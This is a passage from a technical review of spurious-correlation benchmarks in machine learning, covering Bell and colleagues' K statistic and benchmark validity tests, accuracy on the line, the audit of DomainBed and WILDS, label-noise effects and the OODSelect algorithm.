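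If the reweighted model typically gives the true label a probability of 0.75 and the ERM model gives it 0.20, the ratio is 3.75 and $K = \ln 3.75 = 1.32$, the value Bell and colleagues report for Waterbirds. $K$ is 0 if the two models do equally well and negative if reweighting makes the model worse on this group.

$K$ is strictly a log-likelihood ratio, although Bell and colleagues call it a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor averages each model's likelihood over all the parameter values it might have, whereas $K$ uses one trained network of each kind, so it depends on how those two networks were trained.

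$K$ also depends on confidence, not only accuracy. The ERM and reweighted models could both misclassify every image in the worst group of a two-class task, with the ERM model giving the true labels a probability of 0.01 and the reweighted model giving them 0.40. $K$ would then be $\ln 40$, or 3.7, which is higher than for any of the benchmarks, even though both models have 0% accuracy on that group.

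To see how much the training settings matter, Bell and colleagues recalculated $K$ with other learning rates and batch sizes, always changing the settings for both models together. Each new set of values correlated above 0.9 with the original set, so benchmarks roughly keep their relative positions, though the values could still shift. The batch-size check leaves out two datasets with low $K$, NICO++ and Dollar Street (photographs of household objects from around the world), because training on them became unstable.

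### Why mutual information is not enough

Researchers already had a simpler measure of a spurious correlation, the mutual information that Yang and colleagues use in normalized form. It is the amount by which knowing the attribute $A$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, which measures uncertainty about it, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the entropy that remains once the attribute is known. Mutual information depends only on how many examples each group contains, so it covers only the first of the three conditions. If random noise replaced every background in Waterbirds, the mutual information would stay the same, but no model could use the backgrounds. Similarly, a network that receives only grayscale images cannot use color on Colored MNIST, even if color and label are strongly correlated.

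Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds and CelebA to check that $K$ behaves better:

| Change to the dataset | Effect on K |
|---|---|
| Stronger correlation between label and attribute (Waterbirds and CelebA) | Rises |
| More noise in the backgrounds (Waterbirds) | Falls |
| Plain gray backgrounds (Waterbirds) | Falls about as far as with pure noise |
| More noise on the birds (Waterbirds) | Rises |
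| More errors in the attribute labels (Waterbirds) | Becomes worse at detecting the correlation |

Background noise lowers $K$ only if the background and the label are already correlated. The gray backgrounds are used in case a network memorizes the noise. Noise in the backgrounds or on the birds does not change mutual information.

Bell and colleagues built two datasets that give a more direct comparison. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with streets and farmland as backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants contains photographs of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the attribute. Both have the same group sizes as Waterbirds, so all three have the same mutual information. But continents are hard to recognize in photographs. A simple classifier using a pretrained network's features could tell animals from plants but did no better than chance on the continent. $K$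 is 1.32 for both Waterbirds and Citybirds but only 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants.

Part of that drop could be because telling animals from plants is easier than telling kinds of birds apart. The tests with noise separate these influences better because they alter only the background or only the bird.

### Which benchmarks pass

Here are the results for ten of the 11 benchmarks, ordered by $K$. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points:

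| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy over groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy over methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
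| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the three requirements, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet the first two but lack convergent validity. They treat the eleventh benchmark, NICO++, as valid. It has the lowest $K$, at −0.47, and its convergent validity is between those of CivilComments and CheXpert.

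This gives one explanation for why Waterbirds and NICO++ disagree. They differ by 1.79 in $K$, so if both are valid, they should disagree. The spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty in Waterbirds but little or none in NICO++, which fits Yang and colleagues' classification.

The three requirements don't include a high $K$, so a benchmark can pass them all even if the spurious correlation hardly affects it, as NICO++ does. Passing therefore doesn't establish that a benchmark measures how well methods deal with spurious correlations. A reader also has to check $K$.

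The first two requirements are nearly the same in practice. Across the ten benchmarks in the table, the correlation between the two spreads is 0.93. Bell and colleagues also noticed this strong relation. They suggest that a benchmark could in principle meet the first requirement and fail the second, though they found none that did. One likely reason is that methods have little to improve when ERM already performs about equally well across groups.

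ERM can also fail without a spurious correlation. Animals vs. Plants was designed to have no usable spurious correlation, yet ERM's accuracy varies by 6.47 points across its groups, about half as much as on Waterbirds. Animals and plants may not be equally hard to classify, and one class is about three times as common as the other. Either difference would make accuracy uneven even if the model did not use the continent.

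### Two verdicts in doubt

ImageNetBG's failure is due more to its missing attribute labels than to its images. Without those labels, its groups are its classes, which are equally common. Reweighting equal groups changes nothing, so $M_{\text{RW}}$ and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ are the same kind of model and $K$ is near 0 regardless of the backgrounds. Several methods also reduce to ERM, which narrows the spread over methods.

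The spread of 0.65 points over groups is suspiciously small. Each of the nine classes has about 450 test images, so even if a model's true accuracy were 85% on every class, chance alone would spread the measured accuracies by about 1.7 points. The 0.65 figure may therefore not describe the nine classes. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their tests depend on well-defined group labels, so a fair test of ImageNetBG would first require labeling the backgrounds.

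The verdict on MultiNLI has a different weakness. Bell and colleagues state that $K$ depends on the network, so a value from BERT can't be compared with one from a ResNet. Only two of the 11 benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments, contain text, so each has just one other text benchmark to compare with, which is too few to fit a slope. Their convergent validity scores must therefore rely on comparisons with image benchmarks, and Bell and colleagues rule out such comparisons when they choose methods by $K$.

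MultiNLI's low $K$ may also reflect a failure of reweighting rather than a harmless attribute. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on this dataset, reweighting with fixed weights did slightly worse than ERM, while GroupDRO did much better. The groups would therefore seem hardly to matter under a statistic that compares ERM with reweighting, but to matter a good deal under one that compares it with GroupDRO.

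Bell and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers use MultiNLI, not of the dataset itself. MultiNLI's creators meant it to test language understanding, and other researchers later adopted it as a spurious-correlation benchmark.

### No cut-offs

None of the three requirements has a cut-off. MetaShift and Animals vs. Plants pass with spreads over methods of 2.95 and 2.96 points, while ImageNetBG fails with a spread of 2.16, about 0.8 points lower.

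That is a fragile basis because one weak method can inflate the spread. In the SubpopBench scores without attribute labels, the spread over 17 methods is 2.9 points on MetaShift and 2.1 on ImageNetBG, almost the same as in the rerun. LfF is the worst method on both, and without it the spreads fall to 1.6 and 1.5 points. On MultiNLI, poor results from CVaRDRO and LfF raise the spread from 1.4 to 4.5 points. A benchmark can therefore seem to distinguish well between methods when it only separates one or two poor performers from the rest.

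Convergent validity has no cut-off either, and its values are imprecise. With 22 methods, a correlation of around 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.2. The slope of a line fitted to ten such correlations, at the distances in $K$ between these benchmarks, has a standard error of at least 0.1. MetaShift's slope of 0.15 is therefore compatible both with zero, which would fail the test, and with CheXpert's 0.33.

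Bell and colleagues reply to this kind of objection in general terms. They distinguish between meeting a requirement and passing their current test for it, and they recommend weighing several kinds of evidence together. This fits the view that validity is a matter of degree, but it makes their firmer statements harder to justify, such as the list of valid benchmarks that practitioners should average over.

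### Agreement that was built in

Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest convergent validity, partly because they correlate with each other. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds with the program that generates Waterbirds, changing only the backgrounds. The two have the same $K$, so their correlation is at the far end of the line, where it strongly influences the slope.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that Waterbirds correlated at 0.95 with its near copy and at 0.4 with every other benchmark, regardless of $K$. The fitted slope would be 0.14, a third of the reported 0.41, even though $K$ predicted nothing except the resemblance between the two bird datasets. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, agreement between such similar tests is evidence of reliability.

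As a reliability check, the pair is informative, and the result is sobering. Bell and colleagues list the scores of four methods on both:

| Method | Waterbirds | Citybirds |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 86.98 | 88.52 |
| ReWeight | 86.68 | 90.50 |
| ReSample | 85.57 | 88.16 |
| GroupDRO | 84.79 | 89.46 |

LISA ranks first on Waterbirds and ReWeight ranks first on Citybirds, and the rank correlation over these four methods is zero. The best and worst of the four differ by only about two points on each benchmark, so much of the reordering is probably noise. Still, if two versions of one benchmark rank good methods differently, there is little reason to expect a benchmark with different images and a different task to match either ranking.

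### K and the methods it helps to judge

$K$ compares reweighting with ERM, and the benchmarks rank both methods. If two benchmarks have a similar $K$, ReWeight has a similar advantage over ERM on both. This contributes to the correlation between their scores, particularly because ReSample, CBLoss and several other methods are close relatives of ReWeight. Some link between $K$ and agreement would therefore appear even if $K$ had nothing to do with spurious correlations.

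Bell and colleagues tested the related worry that $K$ might depend on their choice of reference method. They recalculated $K$ for all the benchmarks and altered datasets using GroupDRO instead of reweighting, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that $K$ is not peculiar to reweighting, although with so many datasets, the correlation could be this high even if the two versions differed on one of them, such as MultiNLI.

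The result does not remove the overlap, however, because GroupDRO is also a ranked method and also gives more weight to small or difficult groups. A simple check would leave ERM, ReWeight and ReWeight's close relatives out of the scores before correlating the benchmarks. If similarity in $K$ still predicted agreement between benchmarks on the remaining methods, the overlap could not be the explanation.

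### CheXpert and the rare class

CheXpert has the second-highest $K$, but Yang and colleagues do not classify it as containing a spurious correlation. Either they missed one, or $K$ is also affected by other properties of a dataset.

The first possibility is real, because mutual information doesn't measure how easily a network learns the attribute. But if a patient's race and gender carry little information about whether a scan is abnormal, using them can't help a model much, even if it detects them easily.

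The second possibility follows from the way $K$ is built. Weighting examples by the inverse of their group's size also balances the classes. Consider a dataset in which 10% of the scans belong to the rarer class, as in CheXpert, and the attribute has no relation to the label. Take a scan from the rarer class whose features are twice as common in that class as in the other:

- A model that has learned the true class frequencies puts the odds at 2 to 9, which gives the true label a probability of 0.18.
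- A model trained on balanced classes puts the odds at 2 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.67.

If this scan is typical of the worst group, $K$ is $\ln(0.67/0.18)$, or 1.3. That is close to CheXpert's value of 1.35, even though this example has no spurious correlation.

Class imbalance raises $K$ less when the label is easier to learn. If the features were 100 times as common in the rarer class, the two probabilities would be 0.92 and 0.99, and $K$ would be only 0.08. This may be why Animals vs. Plants has a low $K$ despite its uneven classes. That result does not rule out a large effect on a difficult task such as reading X-rays. Comparing the reweighted model with one trained on balanced classes, instead of with ERM, would remove most of this effect.

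Discriminant validity offers another way to look at the problem. Benchmarks of spurious correlations should agree with one another more than they agree with a benchmark of something else. The SubpopBench scores without attribute labels allow a small test with CelebA:

| CelebA compared with | Spurious correlation, according to Yang and colleagues | Correlation over 17 methods |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | No | 0.80 |
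| MetaShift | Yes | 0.42 |
| Waterbirds | Yes | 0.30 |

CelebA agrees best with CheXpert, the one benchmark that is supposed to measure something else. The correlation between them stays at or above 0.79 when any single method is left out. Of the eight benchmarks that Bell and colleagues took from the original study, these two have the most imbalanced classes, so a method's ability to cope with a rare class probably explains much of the agreement.

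This test is harsher than one with full labels, because methods without attribute labels can balance only the classes. With 17 methods, the 95% intervals for the three correlations also overlap. But the test shows how two benchmarks can have a high $K$ and agree with each other for a reason other than a spurious correlation.

### A flaw that all the benchmarks share

Jacobs and Wallach define convergent validity as requiring comparison with measures already shown to be valid. They warn that agreement with unvalidated measures can give a false sense of security. For example, COMPAS scores would probably correlate well with scores from other systems that treat arrests as crimes, and the agreement would hide their shared flaw.

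Bell and colleagues have no such established measure. They compare benchmarks with others that have passed their first two tests, which require only that accuracy vary across groups and across methods. The benchmarks also share a software library and a scoring rule, and the image benchmarks share a pretrained network. The measuring procedures are therefore far from independent in Campbell and Fiske's sense, and methods that suit the shared procedure would do well on all of the benchmarks.

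*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks share such a flaw, because their test data do not penalize a model for using the spurious feature. Such benchmarks could agree perfectly with one another and still reward the wrong models.

### Whether CelebA is acceptable

CelebA does well on all three tests and has the highest $K$, but Bell and colleagues say researchers should not use it for benchmarking. Its attribute is binary gender, which annotators assigned from photographs. Bell and colleagues argue that tying hair color to this label reinforces views about gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

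They treat this as a question of acceptability, separate from validity. Jacobs and Wallach instead count the consequences of using a measure, including its effects on society, as part of validity. On either view, a benchmark can score well on the three tests and still face the objection. The objection does not make CelebA's rankings wrong, so researchers who drop CelebA need another benchmark with a strong effect. Datasets of cars or dogs, such as UrbanCars and Spawrious, avoid the problem of labeling people, though both were constructed specifically to contain spurious correlations.

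Researchers have not yet followed the advice. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests its method on benchmarks it calls widely adopted, including CelebA, MultiNLI and MetaShift. Delzer and Bender's 2026 study also includes a task based on CelebA.

### Similar criteria for language models

Researchers who evaluate large language models have arrived at similar tests. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, scored 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, using 11 models from four families. Unlike Bell and colleagues, they state cut-offs:

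| Criterion | How it is computed | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking consistency | Average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the other benchmarks in the same domain | Above 0.7 is high, below 0.4 is low |
| Discriminability | Spread of scores relative to their mean, reduced if many pairs of models score within 2 points of each other | Above 0.4 is good, below 0.2 is minimal |
| Capability alignment | Falls as larger models fail more questions that smaller models of the same family answer correctly | Above 0.6 is good, below 0.4 is a serious problem |

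Ranking consistency corresponds to convergent validity, but a benchmark scores higher on it by agreeing with every other benchmark in the domain. Bell and colleagues expect a valid benchmark to disagree with benchmarks that have a different $K$. Their version suits a field where benchmarks with the same stated purpose pose different problems, provided that $K$ measures the difference correctly.

The cut-offs don't transfer to spurious-correlation benchmarks. Discriminability can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. In the published SubpopBench scores with full labels, that ratio is 0.08 for Waterbirds and 0.15 for NICO++, so both would count as having minimal discrimination. Qian and colleagues compare models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, whose scores naturally differ more than those of one network trained by different methods. A sensible cut-off for mitigation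 methods would be based on the spread of scores across methods relative to the spread across repeated runs.

Their results also give a reason not to rely on agreement alone, since a benchmark that disagrees with the others may be the better one. AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, has the lowest ranking consistency of the 15 benchmarks (0.52) but the highest overall quality score, because it does so well on the other two criteria.

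Qian and colleagues admit that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular. In response, they compare against widely adopted benchmarks, average over several of them, and add the two criteria that need no other benchmark. Wide adoption is a weak safeguard, as MultiNLI's history suggests. Capability alignment is more promising because it compares a benchmark's ranking of models with one that researchers have reason to expect in advance.

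The same idea could apply to spurious-correlation benchmarks, using a model that has no access to the spurious attribute. On Colored MNIST, this model would be a network that receives the digits in grayscale. If the benchmark measures reliance on color, that network should score higher than the same architecture trained by ERM on the colored digits.

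## Theory and audits: when a test set can reveal reliance on a spurious feature

Whether a grayscale network beats one that sees color depends on how often color agrees with the label in the test data. Suppose that a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in all data, while its color gives the right label 90% of the time in the training data. A network that sees both cues and minimizes training error will always predict the label that color indicates, because when the two disagree in the training data, color is three times as likely as shape to be right.

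Shape, the cue the model should use, is right 75% of the time. If color is right 80% of the time in the test data, a model that relies on color still beats one that relies on shape by 5 points, even though the correlation has weakened. If color is right only 10% of the time, the color model loses by 65 points. Relying on color lowers test accuracy only when color is right less than 75% of the time.

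The same test set can fall on either side of this threshold, depending on how the score weights its images. On Waterbirds, the background-only model scores 50% on the unweighted test average, 95% on the weighted average and 0% on the worst group. A model that recognizes 90% of birds on any background would score lower than the background-only model on the weighted average but much higher on the other two.

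### Well-specified and misspecified benchmarks

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Olawale Salaudeen, Nicole Chiou, Shiny Weng and Sanmi Koyejo (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift between training and test data to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. A benchmark is misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the test data.

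Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo stated one such condition in a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. It requires that, in the test data, either the correlation between the spurious feature and the label reverses or the feature's signal becomes sufficiently weak relative to its noise. With colored digits, the correlation reverses when color predicts the label with less than 50% accuracy. Between 50% and 75%, the correlation keeps its direction, but color is too unreliable to be worth using.

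A linear model shows how much noise is enough. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, use one in which an outcome $y$ depends on stable features, and spurious features are noisy copies of the outcome. With one feature of each kind, it is

$$y = x_{\text{inv}} + \epsilon_{\text{inv}}, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = y + \alpha\,\epsilon_{\text{spu}}$$

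Let both noise terms have a variance of 1. The factor $\alpha$ differs between the training and the test data. A model that uses only $x_{\text{inv}}$ has a mean squared error of 1 in both. The best model on the training data also gives $x_{\text{spu}}$ a weight of $\beta = 1/(1+\alpha_{\text{train}}^2)$, which lowers its training error below 1. Its error on the test data is $(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^2\alpha_{\text{test}}^2$, and this exceeds 1 exactly when

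$$\alpha_{\text{test}}^2 > 1 + 2\,\alpha_{\text{train}}^2$$

If the noise variance is 0.25 in training, it has to rise above 1.5, a sixfold increase, before using the spurious feature does any harm. On a test set where the variance only triples, models that use the feature would still score better. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for many features: adding a spurious feature always lowers the error on data like the training data, and raises the error on other data if the noise changes enough.

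A test set from a new hospital may not produce such a change. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes Koyejo's example of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from images that often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. The model would miss patients who had not yet been treated. If the second hospital also took many of its images after treatment, the tube would predict the label there too, and a test on its data would favor a model that relied on the tube.

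### Accuracy on the line

Researchers can rarely measure how accurately a spurious feature predicts the label in natural data, because they don't know what the feature is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore look at a pattern they can measure without identifying the feature. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on data like the training data (in-distribution) with their accuracy on data from another source (out-of-distribution). The two accuracies were strongly correlated for variants of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photo collections, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task about object pose.

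The points lie close to a line after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the corresponding point on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2, so the scale stretches out differences near 100%. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is this transformation, the pattern holds for a set of models $f$ when some slope $a$ and small tolerance $\epsilon$ satisfy

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } f$$

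The colored digits show why a positive slope is a bad sign in a benchmark of spurious correlations. Imagine models that follow color on a share $\lambda$ of images and shape on the rest, and let $c$ be color's accuracy in the test data. Their in-distribution accuracy is $0.75 + 0.15\lambda$, and their out-of-distribution accuracy is $0.75 + (c - 0.75)\lambda$. As $\lambda$ varies, the models trace a straight line with a slope of

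$$\frac{c - 0.75}{0.15}$$

For each point of accuracy gained in distribution, out-of-distribution accuracy rises by a third of a point when $c = 0.8$ and falls by 4.3 points when $c = 0.1$. The slope is positive exactly when relying on color does not lower test accuracy.

This clean result requires models that differ only in how much they rely on color. Real models also differ in skill. Here are four that read shapes with an accuracy of either 60% or 75%, on test data in which color is right half the time:

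| Accuracy when using shape | Share of images on which the model follows color | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 20% | 66% | 58% |
| 75% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 20% | 78% | 70% |

Relying on color lowers out-of-distribution accuracy at both levels of skill, so the test penalizes it. Yet the correlation between the last two columns is 0.84, because the differences in skill outweigh the differences in reliance. Accuracy on the line across many architectures is thus weaker evidence against a benchmark than it appears. Comparisons of mitigation methods usually hold the network fixed, which removes much of the variation in skill, so the same benchmark might work well for comparing them.

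The absence of a positive correlation is also ambiguous. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in a large study that Teney and colleagues discuss, found some datasets on which every model did badly out of distribution, whatever its in-distribution accuracy. On others, models with the same in-distribution accuracy differed widely out of distribution. Accuracy on the line is absent in both cases, but a test that every model fails can't show which models avoided the spurious feature. A clearly negative correlation is more informative.

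### The audit of DomainBed and WILDS

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, the two main collections for testing models on new domains. Most of the datasets showed accuracy on the line, and the researchers classified these as misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. This offers a second explanation for the strong results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported for carefully tuned ERM on DomainBed. The alternatives to ERM may be ineffective, or the cues they train a model to ignore may improve accuracy on the test data.

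Only a few datasets meet the condition. Colored MNIST can meet it by design, but only in one of its three environments, where color usually disagrees with the label. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), baseline methods did poorly in that environment but kept high accuracy in the other two. Averaging over the three would mix one severe test with two mild ones. Stanford HAI lists a related recommendation from the audit, that researchers should be wary of averaging results across datasets.

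Whether a benchmark is well specified depends on its training set as well as its test set. When the TCRI experiments included another environment, in which color disagreed with the label 80% of the time, accuracy in the worst environment came much closer to the median. The test images with reversed colors had not changed, but models could now learn from other data in which color was misleading.

CivilComments is a less clear case. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied their framework to it and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text as well as in images. But when a later study used one demographic group's comments as the test data, average accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.98 with in-distribution accuracy. As on Waterbirds, the conclusion can depend on the choice of test examples and score.

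For new benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the relation between features and labels without researchers causing the change. For example, a pandemic might change which patients a hospital X-rays and what equipment it uses. Such data would contain a real shift and, unlike data from a second hospital chosen for convenience, would come with a reason to expect old associations to fail.

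### Are harmful spurious correlations simply uncommon?

A more reassuring interpretation of accuracy on the line is that spurious features do little harm under the changes that models face in practice. Miller and colleagues found the pattern under such changes, in natural data from new places and new cameras. If spurious features did much harm there, models that exploited them should have fallen below the line. Wenzel and colleagues also saw no trade-off between accuracy and robustness in their data, and advised practitioners who want robust models to concentrate on in-distribution accuracy.

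On this view, the audit's term "misspecified" doesn't fit the datasets. A hospital whose future patients resemble the test patients should choose the model that does best on them, even if it uses the equipment in the image. A correlation that holds wherever the model is used isn't spurious in any practical sense. This is a serious objection to using the audit to judge DomainBed and WILDS in general, since their datasets may still predict average performance well. But it doesn't make them valid tests of mitigation methods, because a dataset without a harmful cue can't show whether a method removes one.

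The reassurance is limited by the evidence behind it, which covers only the sites researchers happened to collect and the models they happened to train, and uses scores averaged over all test examples. Later work has found problems with the choice of models and with the averaging.

### Inverse correlations

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed negative correlations because they sampled too narrow a range of models. Their main example is Camelyon17, the tissue-scan dataset in WILDS. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, froze the feature layers, and retrained the last layer of each with ten more seeds for one to ten epochs. This gave 1,000 models trained by ERM.

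Within nearly every one of the ten networks, the retrained models that did better in distribution did worse at the new hospital. The pattern was faint, since their in-distribution accuracies hardly varied. To widen the range, Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty that made the members of a set rely on different features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

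Here $h$ is the feature vector of image $x$, and $g_i$ is the $i$-th last layer. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ shows which features that layer's output is most sensitive to, so the penalty is large when two layers are sensitive to the same features. The resulting models showed the negative trend clearly, alongside a second group of models with a positive trend. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell.

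When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the ERM models trained for ten epochs, the trend disappeared, leaving a vertical line. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern for this dataset.

They then tested five more datasets with standard methods, without the diversity penalty:

- On Waterbirds and on a collection of scientific abstracts from different years, there was a clear trade-off, both between training epochs and between methods.
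- On CivilComments, the trade-off was pronounced when they trained the whole language model and minimal when they trained only its last layer.
- On yearbook portraits from different periods, the correlation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
- On hospital readmissions, the correlation was mostly positive.

These results show that inverse correlations occur in real data, but not that they are common. The clearest pattern on Camelyon17 comes from models that nobody would train for ordinary use. Waterbirds is artificial, and the usual score on both Waterbirds and CivilComments covers only the worst group, where a misleading cue lowers performance most. Teney and colleagues themselves consider it difficult to estimate how often inverse correlations occur.

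Selecting only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy discards any model that gave up some of that accuracy to do better out of distribution. Lynch and colleagues selected models this way on Spawrious and then reported no correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. All their methods scored 98% to 99% in distribution, which left almost no variation to correlate. Teney and colleagues object that this design could not have detected a trade-off.

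### Label noise

Errors in the training labels can also make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The test data had correct labels and a weaker link between color and label. The two accuracies rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, models that did better on one did worse on the other.

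They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images, in which the type of object was correlated with the region:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Complete | Negative |
| Noisy | Incomplete | Positive, but weaker |
| Clean | Complete | Positive |

The spurious correlation was not enough by itself to produce an inverse relation, although further experiments suggested that it was necessary. The explanation is that a network can't use the real signal to memorize a wrong label, because that signal indicates the right one. It has to use irrelevant features, which may change in new data.

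Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. Let $k$ be the number of irrelevant features it uses, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. Let $\gamma$ measure how far the shift pushes these features against the weights on average, $\sigma$ how much the shift varies, and $C$ the highest score of any example that the classifier labels positive. If $C$ is at most $k\tau\gamma$, the probability that the shift flips the label of such an example is at least

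$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

With $\tau = M = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 2$, the bound is 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. More training data can make the problem worse, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations with 300 features, only one of them relevant, larger noisy datasets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

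Label noise may be a simpler explanation for part of the effect on Colored MNIST. Wrong labels limit how accurate shape can be in the training data, but shape can be right almost every time when the test labels are correct. This raises the break-even point from about 75% to nearly 100%, so relying on color instead of shape lowers test accuracy even if color is still right 80% of the time. On either explanation, a negative correlation depends partly on label quality and training length, as well as on the spurious correlation.

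### OODSelect

Averaging over test examples can hide a negative correlation even when the sample of models is broad. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed an algorithm called OODSelect to look for subsets of a test set in which the line slopes downward. It works in five steps:

1. Train a large number $N$ of varied models on the same training data and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
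2. Run every model on all $d$ out-of-distribution examples and record the results in a matrix $Z$, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies example $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise.
3. Divide the models at random into three sets, with 60% for choosing examples, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test.
4. With the first set of models, find the $S$ examples for which the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on those examples is lowest, and use the second set to pick the best configuration.
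5. Report the correlation for the third set of models, which had no part in the choice.

Trying every possible subset in step 4 would take far too long. Salaudeen and colleagues instead give each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize

$$\text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\right) + \lambda\left(S - \sum_j s_j\right)^2$$

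The accuracies are probit-transformed, and the second term keeps the total weight close to the desired number of examples.

They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, from more than 35 architectures. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they list whose correlation is −0.3 or lower. VLCS, PACS and Terra Incognita come from DomainBed. The test data are photographs from a different collection for VLCS, sketches for PACS, and wildlife pictures from a new location for Terra Incognita.

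| Test data | Examples | Correlation on all of them | Size of subset | Pearson on subset | Spearman on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
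| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

For the chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues also give slightly different figures, 0.86 overall and −0.60 on the 55,000 images. Smaller subsets often have stronger correlations, such as −0.77 on 1,000 images from Terra Incognita and −0.99 on 30,000 chest X-rays.

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude from the rank correlations that outliers do not drive their results, but this does not hold for every dataset. It holds for CivilComments and for the chest X-rays, where Spearman's coefficient is also −0.99 on 30,000 images. On the subsets from hospital 5 and PACS, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models probably produce the negative Pearson coefficient. On the 1,000 images from Terra Incognita, the rank correlation is only −0.22.

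They compared the selected subsets with two controls. The first was random subsets of the chest X-rays, which had about the same correlation as the full set once they contained a few thousand images, so a smaller sample alone does not reverse the correlation. The second was the examples that the most models misclassified, used to check whether OODSelect merely finds difficult examples. Small subsets of these usually had a correlation of about 0, as expected if nearly every model gets every example wrong.

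The second control's correlation varies with subset size. Among the chest X-rays, it is −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified images and 0.84 for the top 55,000. At hospital 5, the 2,500 most misclassified images have a rank correlation of −0.74, while OODSelect's subset of that size has one of 0.26. Difficulty and inverse correlation are therefore not fully separate in these data, though difficulty alone clearly can't explain the result for 30,000 chest X-rays, where the control's correlation is 0.26.

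### Does a selected subset reveal a spurious cause?

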